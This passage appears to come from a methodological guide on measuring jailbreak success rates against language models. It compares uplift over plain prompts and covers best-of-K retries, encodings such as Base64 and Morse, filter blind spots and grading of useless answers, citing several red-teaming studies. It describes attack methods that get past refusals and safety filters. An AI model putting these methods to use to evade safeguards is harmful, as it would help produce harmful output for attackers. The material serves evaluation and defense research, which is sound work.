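Fraud has the larger difference, with four times as many additional harmful responses as weapons, but weapons has the larger ratio, which means the target's protection against weapons requests weakens far more in proportion. None of these measures accounts for severity, which has to be judged separately. Five more usable answers about weapons could easily matter more than twenty more phishing emails.

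The ranking by ratio depends on which outcome the team counts. If it counts non-harmful responses, the rate for fraud falls from 80% to 60%, a loss of a quarter, and the rate for weapons falls from 99% to 94%, a loss of about a twentieth. Fraud then looks worse by ratio as well as by difference. Switching outcomes only reverses the sign of the difference and inverts the odds ratio, so the rankings by those two measures stay the same.

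Cisco's results include a real example of the same disagreement. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% with single-turn attacks to 24.68% with multi-turn ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. GPT-5.4 had the larger increase by ratio (ninefold against fourfold), but Gemini 3 Pro had the larger increase by difference (55 percentage points against 22). The odds ratios, 11.6 for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, suggest the two models were about equally affected. A headline that reported only the ninefold increase would be accurate, but it would suggest that GPT-5.4 was the weaker model, even though its multi-turn rate was about a third of Gemini's.

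Combining hazards into a single figure raises a similar problem. Promptfoo suggests asking whether any published ASR averages over prompts or over categories. In the fraud and weapons example, both methods give a difference of 12.5 points because the two categories are the same size, but pooling the prompts gives a ratio of 2.2, while averaging the two categories' ratios gives 4.0. When the categories differ in size, the difference also depends on the method, so the write-up should name the method whether it reports a difference or a ratio.

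### Uplift or the absolute rate

The uplift doesn't matter to the people a harmful response could hurt. If one in five Base64 requests yields a usable phishing email, it makes no difference to the bank customers it targets whether plain requests would have worked nearly as well. Anyone deciding whether to release a system should therefore look at the absolute rates, including the baseline, since many people who misuse a system won't disguise their requests.

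Uplift can rise even when a system gets safer. Suppose the developer of the invented target improves its refusals, so that the baseline rate falls from 5% to 1% and the ASR for Base64 falls from 12% to 10%. Both rates are lower, but the uplift has grown from 7 percentage points to 9. The easiest way for a developer to lower uplift would be to let the baseline rate rise. Uplift is therefore a poor safety target and a poor basis for ranking systems by safety.

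Uplift is a better measure than the absolute rate for deciding what to fix, because the absolute rate is a bad guide to what caused the harmful responses. Suppose the ASR for Base64 falls from 12% to 8% between two versions of a model, and the baseline falls from 5% to 1%. The uplift is 7 points in both versions, so the more likely explanation is that the new version refuses more in general and is no better at recognizing a disguised request. A developer who looked only at the ASR might conclude that the new version handles encoded text better. MLCommons reports uplift in its jailbreak benchmark as the Resilience Gap.

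For some purposes the baseline isn't needed at all. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tests two jailbreaks, T and C, on one system and gets success rates of 65% and 40%. If both used the same seed prompts under the same conditions, T is ahead by 25 points whatever the baseline is, because subtracting the same number from both rates doesn't change the gap. But a claim about how much *more effective* T is does depend on the baseline:

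| Baseline rate | Uplift of T | Uplift of C | T's uplift compared with C's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | +60 points | +35 points | 1.7 times as large |
| 35% | +30 points | +5 points | 6 times as large |
| 45% | +20 points | −5 points | C does worse than the plain request |

In the bottom row, a jailbreak with a success rate of 40% is counterproductive.

A report that gives both rates doesn't have to choose a single measure of uplift. Readers can calculate the difference, the ratio and the ordinary odds ratio from 5% and 12%, but they can't recover either rate from "7 points" or "2.4 times" alone. Promptfoo also advises reporting both results. Readers still can't work out the gains and losses from the two rates, so a full report would also print the four counts, which fit on one line.

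### A vendor's table of increases

A table that gives only the increase is hard to interpret. Promptfoo, for example, lists an increase of 20–30% for Base64 and several other encodings. Before relying on that range, a developer needs to know whether it means percentage points or a relative increase, which target it describes and how Promptfoo arrived at it.

The unit matters most when the baseline is low. With 200 seed prompts and a baseline of 5%, the two readings are far apart:

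| Reading of "20–30%" | ASR for the encoded requests | Additional harmful responses out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 25–35% | 40–60 |
| Relative percent | 6–6.5% | 2–3 |

In the hypothetical Base64 example, the rate rises from 5% to 12%. That rise is well below the range if measured in percentage points (7 points) and far above it if measured relative to the baseline (140%). A developer could report the same result as reassuring or alarming. The term "relative increase" wouldn't make clear which measure is meant, since people also use it loosely for any rise from a baseline.

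Promptfoo's table gives an increase of 70–90% for most of its multi-turn strategies, and one of the company's own tests suggests that this means percentage points. Promptfoo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its release day, December 11, 2025, and reported a baseline rate of 4.3%, rising to 61.0% with single-turn jailbreaks and 78.5% with multi-turn ones. The multi-turn rise is 74 points, which falls within the table's range, while the relative increase is about 1,700%. A relative increase of 70–90% would have raised the rate only to about 8%.

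This is suggestive at best, because the test covered only one model and used stronger attacks than a simple encoding. The 78.5% is itself between 70% and 90%, so the numbers would fit equally well if the column listed plain success rates. The entry "None" for unmodified prompts is evidence against that reading, since those prompts have a success rate too.

The column heading has an asterisk, and the note it refers to is the place to check for a unit, target and method. The underlying data do not provide them. The table is supplied by a file called *strategies.ts*, and a copy on the code-hosting site DagsHub stores each range as fixed text beside the strategy's description and cost, with no target, sample size or measurement date. The copy lacks some strategies that Promptfoo now recommends, so it is probably an older version, yet every strategy that appears in both has the same range. If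 Promptfoo has measured these increases again on newer models, the results haven't changed these ranges.

The uplift depends heavily on the target model. In Cisco's tests, the change from single-turn to multi-turn attacks ranged from −35 to +55 points across the 15 models, and turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn rate by 45 points with everything else the same. That one setting made a larger difference than the 20–30% the table gives for Base64, if that range is read as points. No fixed uplift in points can apply to every target either, because rates can't exceed 100%, so an encoding can add at most 15 points to a baseline of 85%.

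The table's uniformity is another reason to doubt it. Promptfoo gives the same 20–30% to 11 of its 14 static strategies, including Pig Latin, speech, text in images and a set of well-known jailbreak templates. Separate measurements of such different transformations would be unlikely to agree this closely. Promptfoo also warns on the same page that static strategies are easy to detect and that developers have often patched their models against them, which is hard to reconcile with a dependable rise of 20 to 30 points on a current model.

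Some rows, such as "Retry", do not measure the effect of a transformation. Retry, listed with an increase of 50–70%, resends test cases that previously exposed a failure. Its success rate is high because the seed prompts were chosen from those that had already worked, so subtracting the baseline for the full set would not give an uplift. For layered strategies, which apply several transformations in sequence, the column lists "Cumulative". If that means the increases add up, an iterative jailbreak at 60–80 points followed by Base64 at 20–30 could add up to 110 points, which is impossible.

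The ranges are best read as rough tiers of strength. A team can use them with the cost column to decide what to run first, but can't tell from them whether Base64 has a larger effect than ROT13.

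## One attempt against many

Red-teamers often give an attack several attempts at each seed prompt and count a success if any attempt gets a harmful response. With K attempts, the result is a best-of-K rate. If the plain prompts get only one attempt each, part of the measured uplift comes from the extra attempts.

### From one attempt to K

Suppose the target gives a harmful response to the phishing request 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others. One attempt fails with probability 0.95. Two attempts both fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and twelve all fail with probability 0.95¹², or about 0.54. At least one of the twelve therefore succeeds 46% of the time. For a success probability of p per attempt:

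best-of-K rate = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 39.5% with 50 and 98% with 392, even though the attack and the target stay the same.

The formula doesn't hold for an attack that adapts each message to the previous refusal, because p changes from one attempt to the next. It also fails when the attempts are near copies of each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on repeated-attempt attacks, describes a run that made a hundred attempts per request with the same encoded text, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only through batching effects, so the hundred attempts were worth little more than one. The paper recommends checking that the number of distinct responses to each request, divided by the number of attempts, is close to 1.

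### Why the average rate isn't enough

The formula applies to a single seed prompt, but a suite contains many, and some are much more likely to succeed than others. The same average rate of 5% can lead to very different best-of-K rates:

| How the successes are spread | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every seed prompt succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 46% | 99% |
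| Half succeed 10% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 36% | 50% |
| A quarter succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| 5% always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, extra attempts don't raise the success rate, because they go to seed prompts that have already succeeded or never will. The top row gives the highest best-of-K rate possible for an average of 5%, because when every seed prompt has the same success rate, the fewest attempts go to prompts that have already succeeded. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore gives an upper bound, and the true best-of-K rate may be far lower.

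Estimating the per-attempt success rate from a best-of-K rate has the same problem. Promptfoo suggests using 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), and warns that this assumes identical, independent attempts. In the bottom row, where the best-of-12 rate is 5%, the formula gives 0.4% per attempt, but the actual per-attempt rate is also 5%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a case in which the average success rate stayed nearly flat while the spread across requests changed. They sent each of 100 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from 2023, 49 times under each of about 50 sampling settings. The one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly canceled out in the average,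 but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For large K, they derive

best-of-K rate ≈ 1 − m × K^(−α)

where m and α depend on the shape of the curve. The more seed prompts have a success probability close to zero, the smaller α is and the more slowly the rate rises. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the attempts halves the share of seed prompts that have not yet succeeded. An attack that succeeds on 60% of them in 100 attempts would then succeed on about 80% in 400.

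Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts. They report an average error of 1.66 percentage points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. A team that can't run 1,000 attempts could use the same approach but would have to fit the plain and transformed conditions separately, since the spread may differ between them.

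### Twelve encodings against one plain prompt

Suppose the team behind the invented suite sends each of its 200 seed prompts once in each of twelve encodings, and counts a seed prompt as broken if any of the twelve gets a harmful response. Suppose also that the encodings have no effect, and that every seed prompt gets a harmful response 5% of the time, whether plain or encoded. The team can then expect to break 46% of the seed prompts. Compared with a one-attempt baseline of 5%, these useless encodings appear to have an uplift of 41 points.

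For a fair comparison, the team also sends each plain prompt twelve times and counts the seed prompts that get at least one harmful response. The plain prompts then score about 46% too, and the expected uplift is zero. If 5% of the seed prompts always succeed and the rest never do, both conditions score 5% and the uplift is again zero. The team doesn't need to know how the successes are spread across seed prompts, because the same spread affects both conditions.

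Calculating the twelve-attempt baseline from the average one-attempt rate can overstate it and hide a real uplift. If half the seed prompts succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the true twelve-attempt baseline is 36%, but calculating it from the 5% average gives 46%. A team that did this would report no uplift for a set of encodings that broke 46% of the seed prompts, when the real uplift was 10 points.

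Sending the plain prompts twelve times takes 2,400 queries instead of 200, the same number as the encodings. The team can reuse the responses to calculate the baseline for any smaller number of attempts. If c of the M stored responses to a seed prompt were harmful, the chance that a random K of them include at least one harmful response is

1 − choose(M − c, K) / choose(M, K)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. For a seed prompt with 2 harmful responses out of 12, the best-of-3 rate is 1 − 120/220, or about 45%. Averaging over the seed prompts gives the rate for the suite. With K equal to 1, this average is also a more stable one-attempt baseline than a single run provides.

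At temperature zero, the comparison is unequal even with the same number of attempts on each side, because the plain attempts are nearly identical while the encodings are twelve different texts. Testing at users' normal temperature helps, and a stricter control also varies the plain text. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest comparing new attacks with Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random changes to the prompt before each attempt. This control tests whether the encodings work better than trivial edits.

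He, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Fair ASR* that a single template that presents the request as computer code succeeded on 62% of 200 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When they counted a request as broken if any of eight such templates worked, the success rate rose to 95.5%.

None of this applies to a team that gives each encoding one attempt and reports twelve separate uplifts. One plain attempt is then a fair comparison for each encoding, although testing twelve makes at least one false positive more likely than testing one would.

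### Plain prompts against published attacks

Some published comparisons have much larger mismatches than twelve to one. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 0.89 for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out from the paper how many responses each method received. Generation Exploitation collected 8 responses under each of 49 sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG refined its added text over 500 steps and then got a single response.

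The 0.89 therefore estimates the chance of at least one harmful response in 392, and the 0.31 estimates the chance that a single response is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues propose a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings it had already produced. Generation Exploitation does not change the wording of the request, so its 0.89 is close to a baseline with hundreds of attempts.

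Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how well plain prompts do with repeated attempts, using the 160 prompts from *JailbreakRadar*. *JailbreakRadar* reported a success rate of 0.88 for the best attack on Llama 2 7B Chat and below 0.6 for most others. Those attacks had up to about 50 attempts per prompt, while the published baseline of 0.31 came from one attempt per prompt. With 50 attempts at temperature 2.0, the plain prompts reached 0.83. The best attack's uplift is 57 points over the one-attempt baseline but only 5 points over the repeated plain prompts.

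The 5 points are only an approximate uplift, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses. They also used twice the highest temperature that Huang and colleagues had tried, and many of the 160 prompts were harmless. The result still shows that a one-attempt baseline can make an attack with 50 attempts look far more effective than it is.

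Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each. They used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. With one response per request, none of their three judges had counted any successes. With 100 responses per request, a search for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, a trained classifier counted 80%, and a model judge with written criteria counted 50%. Some of the responses were incoherent, which helps explain why the judges disagreed so much.

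An informal reading of the responses gave a rate of about 42%. Nguyen and colleagues caution that this reading was subjective, that they had not validated the model judge, and that they ran the experiment only once. They also leave open whether the extra successes reveal harmful behavior that training had suppressed or partly result from sampling so many responses.

Even so, their results show why a baseline of 0 out of 50 is weak evidence that a target always refuses. If every request had a 0.7% chance of success per attempt, trying each of the 50 once would produce no successes about 70% of the time. If each request were tried 100 times, about half would succeed at least once.

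Both sets of experiments used models from 2023, so they can't show how often repeated plain prompts would succeed against a current frontier model. Tests of newer models by He and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Best-of-N jailbreaking, which makes random edits to the prompt, succeeded on 92% and 71% of requests to OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in 2025, with up to 100 attempts per request. Averaged over five targets, its success rate was higher than that of six of the seven attacks that use another language model to write their prompts. Randomly edited prompts are close to plain ones, and much of their success probably comes from the number of attempts.

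### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts makes the comparison fair, but which one wins may still depend on that number. He et al. compared Best-of-N jailbreaking with TAP, in which a second model writes and refines prompts in a branching search. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAP led 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 attempts, but Best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. Feng et al. saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random edits started behind another attack but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt.

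Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, another open model from 2023, by changing how many responses each attack could get. In their original setup, an attack that set each request in a fictional story got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. An attack that repeatedly rewrote the request got up to 25 responses and succeeded on 64%. When both attacks got at most five responses per request, the story attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%.

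The number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Nguyen and colleagues also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. They tested only 50 requests and do not claim the differences are statistically significant.

Uplift can change just as much with the number of attempts. In the invented suite, one attempt gives rates of 5% for plain requests and 12% for Base64. Two extreme ways of spreading the successes lead to opposite results at twelve attempts per condition:

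| Spread of successes | Uplift, 1 attempt | Plain, best of 12 | Base64, best of 12 | Uplift, 12 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain always works on 5% of seed prompts; Base64 works 12% of the time on all of them | +7 points | 5% | 78% | +73 points |
| Plain works 5% of the time on all seed prompts; Base64 always works on 12% of them | +7 points | 46% | 12% | −34 points |

Real results will usually fall between these extremes, but a team can't assume that an uplift measured with one attempt will hold for twelve. The team should state K alongside any uplift, and preferably report the uplift at several values of K.

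### How many attempts GPT-5.2 received

Published results don't always include the number of attempts made in each condition. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) reports 9 successes in 210 plain attacks (4.3%), 122 in 200 single-turn jailbreaks (61.0%) and 161 in 205 multi-turn jailbreaks (78.5%). Each attack could include several individual attempts, called probes, and Promptfoo counted the attack as a success if any probe produced disallowed output. The 615 attacks used 4,229 probes, an average of about seven each, but Promptfoo does not state how many went to each condition. If each plain prompt was sent once, the jailbreaks averaged about ten probes each.

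Promptfoo's documentation also suggests about ten attempts. According to *Meta-Agent Jailbreaks Strategy*, the single-turn method makes up to 10 attempts by default, changing its approach after failures and stopping when it succeeds, so a "single-turn" attack can include many one-message attempts. According to *Hydra Multi-turn Strategy*, the multi-turn method defaults to 10 turns, plus up to 10 chances to undo a refused turn. Promptfoo may have used other defaults in December 2025.

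Promptfoo repeated the test later that day with GPT-5.2's reasoning set to low. The plain rate was 5.2%, the single-turn rate fell to 55.1% and the multi-turn rate fell to 61.8%. The number of probes rose to 5,615 because, according to Promptfoo, its adaptive methods made more attempts against the more resistant model. The difference in attempts makes the two runs harder to compare.

The best-of-K formula can show whether extra attempts alone could explain the results. If the 4.3% is accurate and each plain prompt received one attempt, ten attempts could have raised the plain rate to at most about 35%. If the same few prompts always succeeded, the rate would have stayed at 4.3%. The single-turn uplift would therefore be between 26 and 57 points. Plain prompts would need at least 22 attempts to match the single-turn jailbreaks' 61%, even if every prompt were equally likely to succeed. For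 the multi-turn method, 20 attempts could have raised the plain rate to at most about 58%, still 20 points below the jailbreaks, although a message late in a conversation is not equivalent to a fresh attempt. The jailbreaks probably made GPT-5.2 more likely to produce harmful output, but the usual subtraction may make their effect look about twice as large as it was.

### Attackers who retry

Real attackers don't stop after one refusal. Feng and colleagues argue that tests with few attempts underestimate the risk, because an attacker can automate thousands. Promptfoo likewise considers best-of-K a valid way to model an attacker, and objects only to comparing it with a single attempt. Both are right about the absolute risk, which is what matters when deciding whether to release a system.

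An attacker who can retry a Base64 request can also retry the plain one. If twelve plain attempts work as well as twelve encodings, the attacker gains nothing by encoding the request, and a defense aimed at encodings won't help much. So persistent attackers are a reason to give both conditions more attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the plain requests once and then again with as many attempts as the attack receives, which separates the effect of retrying from that of changing the prompt.

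The realistic number of attempts depends on the system. He and colleagues point out that hosted models have rate limits, and that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. An attacker who runs an open model on private hardware faces none of these limits. The limits may also affect plain and encoded requests differently, since a provider would probably notice a hundred copies of a plain request sooner than a hundred disguised ones. A team with evidence of this could justify allowing more encoded attempts than plain ones, but it should also report the comparison with equal attempts, so readers can see how much of the uplift depends on the extra attempts.

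A best-of-K rate counts a seed prompt as broken if the judge finds at least one harmful response among K, but an attacker also has to recognize that response. This is easy with a phishing email but much harder with technical instructions, where someone without expertise may be unable to tell which of twelve answers is correct. When Chouldechova and colleagues used a separate scoring model instead of the judge to choose the response, the success rate fell only modestly. However, that model was trained in much the same way as the judge, and a human attacker might choose less well.

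## When the target cannot read the encoding

Extra attempts achieve little if the target can't read the request. For a Base64 copy of the phishing request to yield a usable email, the target has to work out what the text says, comply with it and write something good enough to use. The ASR is the product of these three steps:

ASR = d × c × u

d is the share of seed prompts the target decodes, c is the share of decoded prompts it complies with, and u is the share of the resulting answers that are useful enough for the judge to count as harmful. The formula is exact if each share is measured only on prompts that passed the previous step and no undecoded prompt leads to a harmful answer.

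Two invented models show how misleading the product can be:

| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodes | 40% | 95% |
| Complies, once it has decoded | 30% | 15% |
| Gives a useful answer, once it complies | 90% | 90% |
| ASR | 10.8% | 12.8% |

The newer model complies half as often with the requests it understands, but its ASR is higher because it understands more than twice as many. The older model would therefore rank as safer by ASR. If its developer trained it to decode 95% of the prompts and changed nothing else, its ASR would rise to about 26%.

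In plain English d is close to 1, so the baseline rate is roughly compliance times usefulness. An encoding has a positive uplift only if it raises compliance enough to outweigh any losses in decoding and usefulness. When the target decodes 40% of the prompts, compliance must exceed 2.5 times its plain-English level for the uplift to be positive, so an encoding can double compliance and still have a negative uplift.

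### Three targets with the same negative uplift

Suppose the team sends its 200 seed prompts in Morse to three targets, each of which gave 10 harmful responses in plain English:

| Target | Decoded | Complied | Useful answers | ASR | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 20 | 5 | 4 | 2% | −3 points |
| D | 190 | 5 | 4 | 2% | −3 points |
| E | 190 | 40 | 4 | 2% | −3 points |

C can't read most of the Morse, but it complies with a quarter of what it can read. D reads nearly all of it and refuses. E reads it and often complies, but its answers are almost all useless. Only D's result reflects refusals, and even D may be refusing everything in Morse, harmful or not. C and E would probably become more dangerous if their developers made them more capable without changing how they refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) lists both unreadable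 prompts and refusals triggered by a jailbreak's style among the possible causes of the negative gaps it reports.

Some results from 2023 show the difference between failing to read and refusing. *Jailbroken* sorted responses by hand into harmful, refused and unclear, where "unclear" meant that the model had not understood the request or had answered something else. These are the results for 32 harmful prompts, with a Base64 attack that also asked for the reply in Base64:

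| Model and condition | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain | 3% | 97% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, plain | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-4, leetspeak | 9% | 84% | 6% |

Base64 encoding did not raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-output rate, because the model mostly failed to understand the encoded prompts. It rarely refused them, and it also failed on harmless Base64 prompts, so the result doesn't show that its safety training worked. GPT-4 could read Base64, and its harmful-output rate rose by 31 percentage points.

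ROT13's success rate on GPT-4 was only 7 percentage points higher than leetspeak's, but GPT-4 had much more trouble reading ROT13. Excluding unclear responses, 5 of 12 ROT13 prompts succeeded, compared with 3 of 30 leetspeak prompts. These counts are very small, and a refusal doesn't prove that the model read the request. Still, they suggest that a model that refused like GPT-4 but read ROT13 better would have complied with more than 16% of the ROT13 prompts.

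### Controls that separate the causes

The team can estimate d by giving the target harmless tasks in the same encoding and wrapper, at about the same length. A question with a known answer, such as which month follows March, works better than a request to copy out the decoded text, because answering it requires the target to act on what it reads.

A second set of harmless requests tests whether the target refuses requests because of their format. These should be similar in topic to the seed prompts, such as a request for a bank's genuine notice about new opening hours. A target like D passes only if it answers them. Llama-3.1-8B would fail because it refused nearly every request in Cyrillic look-alike letters, harmful or not.

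The remaining factor, usefulness, needs a judge that grades answers instead of only checking for refusals. In the invented suite, suppose the target gets 90% of the harmless Base64 tasks right, and the graded results for the 200 seed prompts are as follows:

| | Plain | Base64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoded | 200 | 180 (estimated) |
| Complied | 11 | 30 |
| Useful answers | 10 | 24 |
| Compliance among decoded prompts | 5.5% | 16.7% |
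| Useful share of the answers | 91% | 80% |

The harmful-output rate rose by a factor of 2.4 overall, but compliance tripled on the requests that the target could read. A target that could read more of the requests but refused the readable ones at the same rate would show a larger uplift.

The estimate of 180 is the weak point because it comes from different text, and harmful requests may be longer or use rarer words. Asking the target to decode the harmful prompts themselves doesn't solve the problem, because the target may refuse.

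Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, used this complication to look for refusals. They asked five models from 2024 to decrypt 78 harmless texts and 100 harmful requests in each of nine ciphers, after showing them one example per cipher. The share of perfect transcriptions varied enormously. (A Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, as ROT13 does.)

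| Model | Caesar, harmless | Caesar, harmful | Morse, harmless | Morse, harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 64% | 95% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 86% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58% | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| Mistral Large | 8% | 5% | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Claude could read both encodings, so its drop of about 35 points on harmful text looks like refusal. GPT-4o transcribed harmful Morse as readily as harmless Morse. Mistral and Gemini scored low, so a Caesar or Morse attack on either would have revealed very little about their refusals.

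A drop in perfect transcriptions can also come from small mistakes. With Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, Claude's share of perfect transcriptions fell from 90% to 58%, but its word and phrase overlap score fell only from 0.98 to 0.89. Refusals would have lowered both sharply, as they did with Caesar, where the overlap score fell from 1.00 to 0.65, so Claude probably got a word or two wrong in many of the Atbash requests.

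The comparison is flawed because the harmless texts, which included Shakespearean lines, legal writing and social media posts, differed from the harmful requests in more than harm. Transcribing a request is also much less harmful than fulfilling it, so a model may reasonably transcribe a request that it would refuse to fulfill. The drops therefore suggest refusal but do not measure c.

### When a filter has to read the encoding too

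Many targets include a filter, often a smaller model, that checks each prompt before or alongside the main model. Ideally for an attacker, the main model can read the encoding and the filter can't. If neither can read it, the filter will also let the prompt through, but the encoding is useless to the attacker.

In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 encodings. They first checked whether the filters' underlying general-purpose models could decode each encoding. Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode 12 of the 19 at all, and Mistral-7B couldn't decode 14. On genuine ciphers, neither filter blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts.

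A filter may pass a harmful prompt because it couldn't read the text, or because it read the text and still classified it as safe. The first failure calls for a filter that reads encoded text better, or a step that decodes the text first, while the second calls for more safety training. To tell them apart, Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for signs of harmful content in a model's internal activity. They trained it on plain prompts and applied it to encoded ones.

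An ordinary significance test suggested that the probe worked on 17 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard, but only 3 and 4 remained after controls for prompt length, unreadable encodings and prompts that the probe had already seen in plain form. Much of the probe's apparent success came from length, since the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length and the encodings preserved the difference. In one Caesar cipher, Llama Guard appeared to recognize the harm in 77 of 100 prompts while blocking none of them, though its underlying model couldn't decode the cipher at all.

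One clear case of the second failure remained. When invisible characters separated the letters of a prompt, the probe found harmful content in about 8 of 100 prompts that Llama Guard passed as safe, and in about 7 of 100 for WildGuard. Even in this case, the probe shows only that the information was present, not that the filter could have used it. A team that wants to know whether a model can read an encoding should start with harmless tasks, because a correct answer is much stronger evidence than a signal in the model's activity.

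### Answers that are no use

A target can read a request, comply with it and still produce nothing useful. In 2023, researchers reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded on GPT-4 43% of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the result and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers, including apparent bomb instructions that contained no actionable information.

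They designed a grader to catch such cases. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the grader calculates

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a cooperative answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 0.75) / 2, or about 0.63.

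Souly and colleagues compared this grader with the median ratings of five people on 1,361 responses. Searching for refusal phrases overstated the harm by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale, while this grader overstated it by 0.01. They also ran 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful prompts against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Most scored far below what their inventors had claimed.

Two more experiments measured answer quality alone. One sent the transformed harmful prompts to Dolphin, a model trained to have no safety refusals, so a low score had to come from a poor answer. The other sent GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions with each jailbreak applied. In both, the jailbreaks that drew the fewest refusals from safety-trained models tended to produce the worst answers.

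This finding may partly reflect the method of counting refusals by searching for refusal phrases. A model that can't read an encoded prompt may answer with gibberish, which contains no refusal phrase. The encoding then appears to avoid refusals while lowering answer quality, even though the model never understood the request.

The grader can also give a high score to a fluent but wrong answer, because its rubric rates how convincing the answer is. The rubric, which Nguyen and colleagues were still using in 2026, includes the instruction to "err on the side of giving higher scores". *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a variant that rates correctness instead and gives the lowest mark if someone using the answer would almost certainly fail. Correctness is closer to what matters, but only a judge that knows the right answer can rate it.

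### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around the need for an expert judge by using questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology and mathematics questions, either with an instruction in the system prompt or with extra training. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's existing refusals and reworded the mathematics to involve bombs, drugs and the like. Then they attacked the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

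tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

The accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect it. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems right. The PAIR attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, reduced that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, two rewriting attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions.

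None of the eight attacks was a cipher. The closest to one was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which reduced accuracy by more than 40% on the hardest mathematics problems. The figures for PAIR are a poor guide to encodings because its rewriter can muddle the question, whereas Base64 preserves every character. In some versions, Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriters to leave the question unchanged, but the rewriters still placed it in an elaborate new context.

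*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent measurements for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. The researchers work at Anthropic and tested five of its models on harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, to imitate an attacker looking for the most effective wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

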